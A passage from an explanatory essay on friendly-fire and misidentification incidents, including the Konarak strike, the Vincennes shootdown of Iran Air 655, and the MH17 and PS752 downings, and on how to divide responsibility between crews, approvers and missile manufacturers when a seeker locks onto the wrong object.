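A missile from the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* hit the support ship *Konarak*, which had placed a practice target near the port of Jask. The strike killed 19 sailors and injured 15. Dahlgren (2020), in *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident*, identifies the missile as a Noor, an anti-ship weapon also known as the C-802. State television, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *19 dead as Iran warship hit by friendly fire in tense Gulf* (2020), explained that the *Konarak* had not put enough distance between itself and the target.

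Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) goes further and reports that the missile locked onto the *Konarak* instead of the target. This is the most likely reading, but state television attributed the strike to the ship's distance from the target and did not describe what the seeker did. The result would have looked the same if the frigate's crew had selected the wrong contact on their radar. The War Zone's *Here’s All That’s Left Of Iranian Navy Ship Struck By Missile* (2020) called the exact circumstances murky. According to RFE/RL (2020), the navy asked people not to speculate until it had completed a "thorough" investigation.

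The failure to keep a safe distance is easier to establish. Both ships were from the same navy and in the same exercise. Requiring the frigate to hold fire until the *Konarak* had reported from a safe distance would have protected the crew against a seeker error and greatly reduced the risk from human error.

#### Why there is no drone in the table

No drone strike of 2025 or 2026 has enough public evidence to belong with these four. The closest is the July 2026 attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, but the public accounts described earlier don't establish which target a person had chosen, so an investigator can't classify the attack as misdirected.

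### When the weapon hits what the crew chose

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died, as NDTV's *3 Indians Died In US Strikes* recounts. The ship's crew had concluded that a radar contact was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the missiles they fired at that contact hit it.

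The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could check the crew's belief that the aircraft was a fighter against data recorded on the ship. The data showed an aircraft climbing along a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. Without the recording, investigators would have relied much more on testimony from sailors who remembered the aircraft descending.

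The mistaken identity mattered because of the ship's rules of engagement. Cox (2018) explains in *The Fog of War* that earlier rules had let US ships fire only in self-defence or if they perceived hostile intent towards a US ship. That April, President Reagan had also allowed them to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. These rules gave no grounds for firing on an airliner on its normal route, but they could justify firing in self-defence on a fighter that seemed to be attacking the cruiser.

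The missiles hit the target the crew chose, so a more accurate seeker wouldn't have helped. The useful changes would have been to how the crew identified aircraft and how the ship's systems presented information to them.

Bode and Watts use this case, among others, to argue that human control over air defence systems can become effectively meaningless, because the systems work so fast and leave operators with impossibly complex tasks. That is a good reason to examine the displays and the time available before blaming the crew. But this still wasn't a seeker error, because people selected this aircraft and ordered the attack, even if the conditions made a mistake likely.

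Officials can also blame the wrong side at first. On 6 June 1982, the crew of the British destroyer HMS *Cardiff* mistook a British Army Gazelle helicopter near the Falklands for an Argentine transport plane and shot it down, killing four soldiers. The British attributed the loss to enemy action until a later inquiry established that *Cardiff* had fired the missile.

### Who answers when the seeker picks something else

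Under Additional Protocol I, a state in an armed conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it can't escape responsibility by showing that the seeker locked on to the wrong object. Individual blame is harder to assign, because it usually depends on what a person intended, knew or should have known. For example, an officer who marked a drone and had good reason to expect the missile to hit it did not intend to attack the airliner it hit instead.

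International investigators concluded that a Russian-made Buk missile system shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. All 298 people aboard died, and a Dutch court found several individuals guilty in 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025). The European Court of Human Rights later held Russia responsible, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. Russia rejected the ruling. The investigators and courts did not have to explain a seeker switching away from the object its crew had chosen.

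Flight 1812 had a less definite legal outcome, because Ukraine's government paid the victims' relatives but its courts did not establish that anyone was at fault. The payments were $200,000 for each victim and totaled $15.6 million between 2003 and 2005. A Kyiv appeals court rejected a claim by four Israeli families who sought $1.1 million each, and another court refused the airline's claim for $15.32 million, the Kyiv Post reported. The airline lost a further appeal in December 2012, according to Interfax's *Top Ukrainian court rejects S7 airline's appeal against compensation ruling* (2012).

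After the *Jag Vivek* accident, the US government sent India "apologies and expressions of regret" but maintained that the freighter had entered a restricted area. An investigator shouldn't treat an apology or a payment as evidence of which step failed.

A party that had no part in choosing the target may still have to pay compensation. Iran's military shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people. A Canadian appeal court upheld the airline's unlimited liability to the victims' relatives because the airline had not proved that it wasn't negligent in leaving Tehran at a time of military tension (UNN's *Court rejects UIA's appeal in PS752 downing case*).

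When a seeker makes an error, it is fairest to hold each person responsible for what they controlled. The crew should answer for what they marked, how old their information was and any warning they ignored. Whoever allowed the shot should answer for the other objects within reach. Most of the known failures in the three exercises were of this second kind, and Felstead reported that after Flight 1812 the deputy speaker of Ukraine's parliament called on the responsible military leaders to resign. The officials who accepted the weapon should answer for error rates they knew about or should have tested. The manufacturer should answer for defects and any test results it withheld, as far as its contract and national law allow.

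The simulation described earlier helps to divide the blame. If the seeker locks on to the ferry in 90 runs out of 100, and nobody had told the crew that this could happen, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who built, tested and approved the missile. If those people had told the crew not to fire near other ships, and the crew fired anyway, most of the responsibility shifts to the crew and their commander.

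Sometimes a seeker that fails in 2 runs out of 100 will hit the wrong object even though testers reported that rate accurately and the crew followed every limit. Perhaps no individual did anything wrong. The state is still responsible for what its forces did, and it has to decide whether a 2% chance of hitting a ferry is acceptable the next time.
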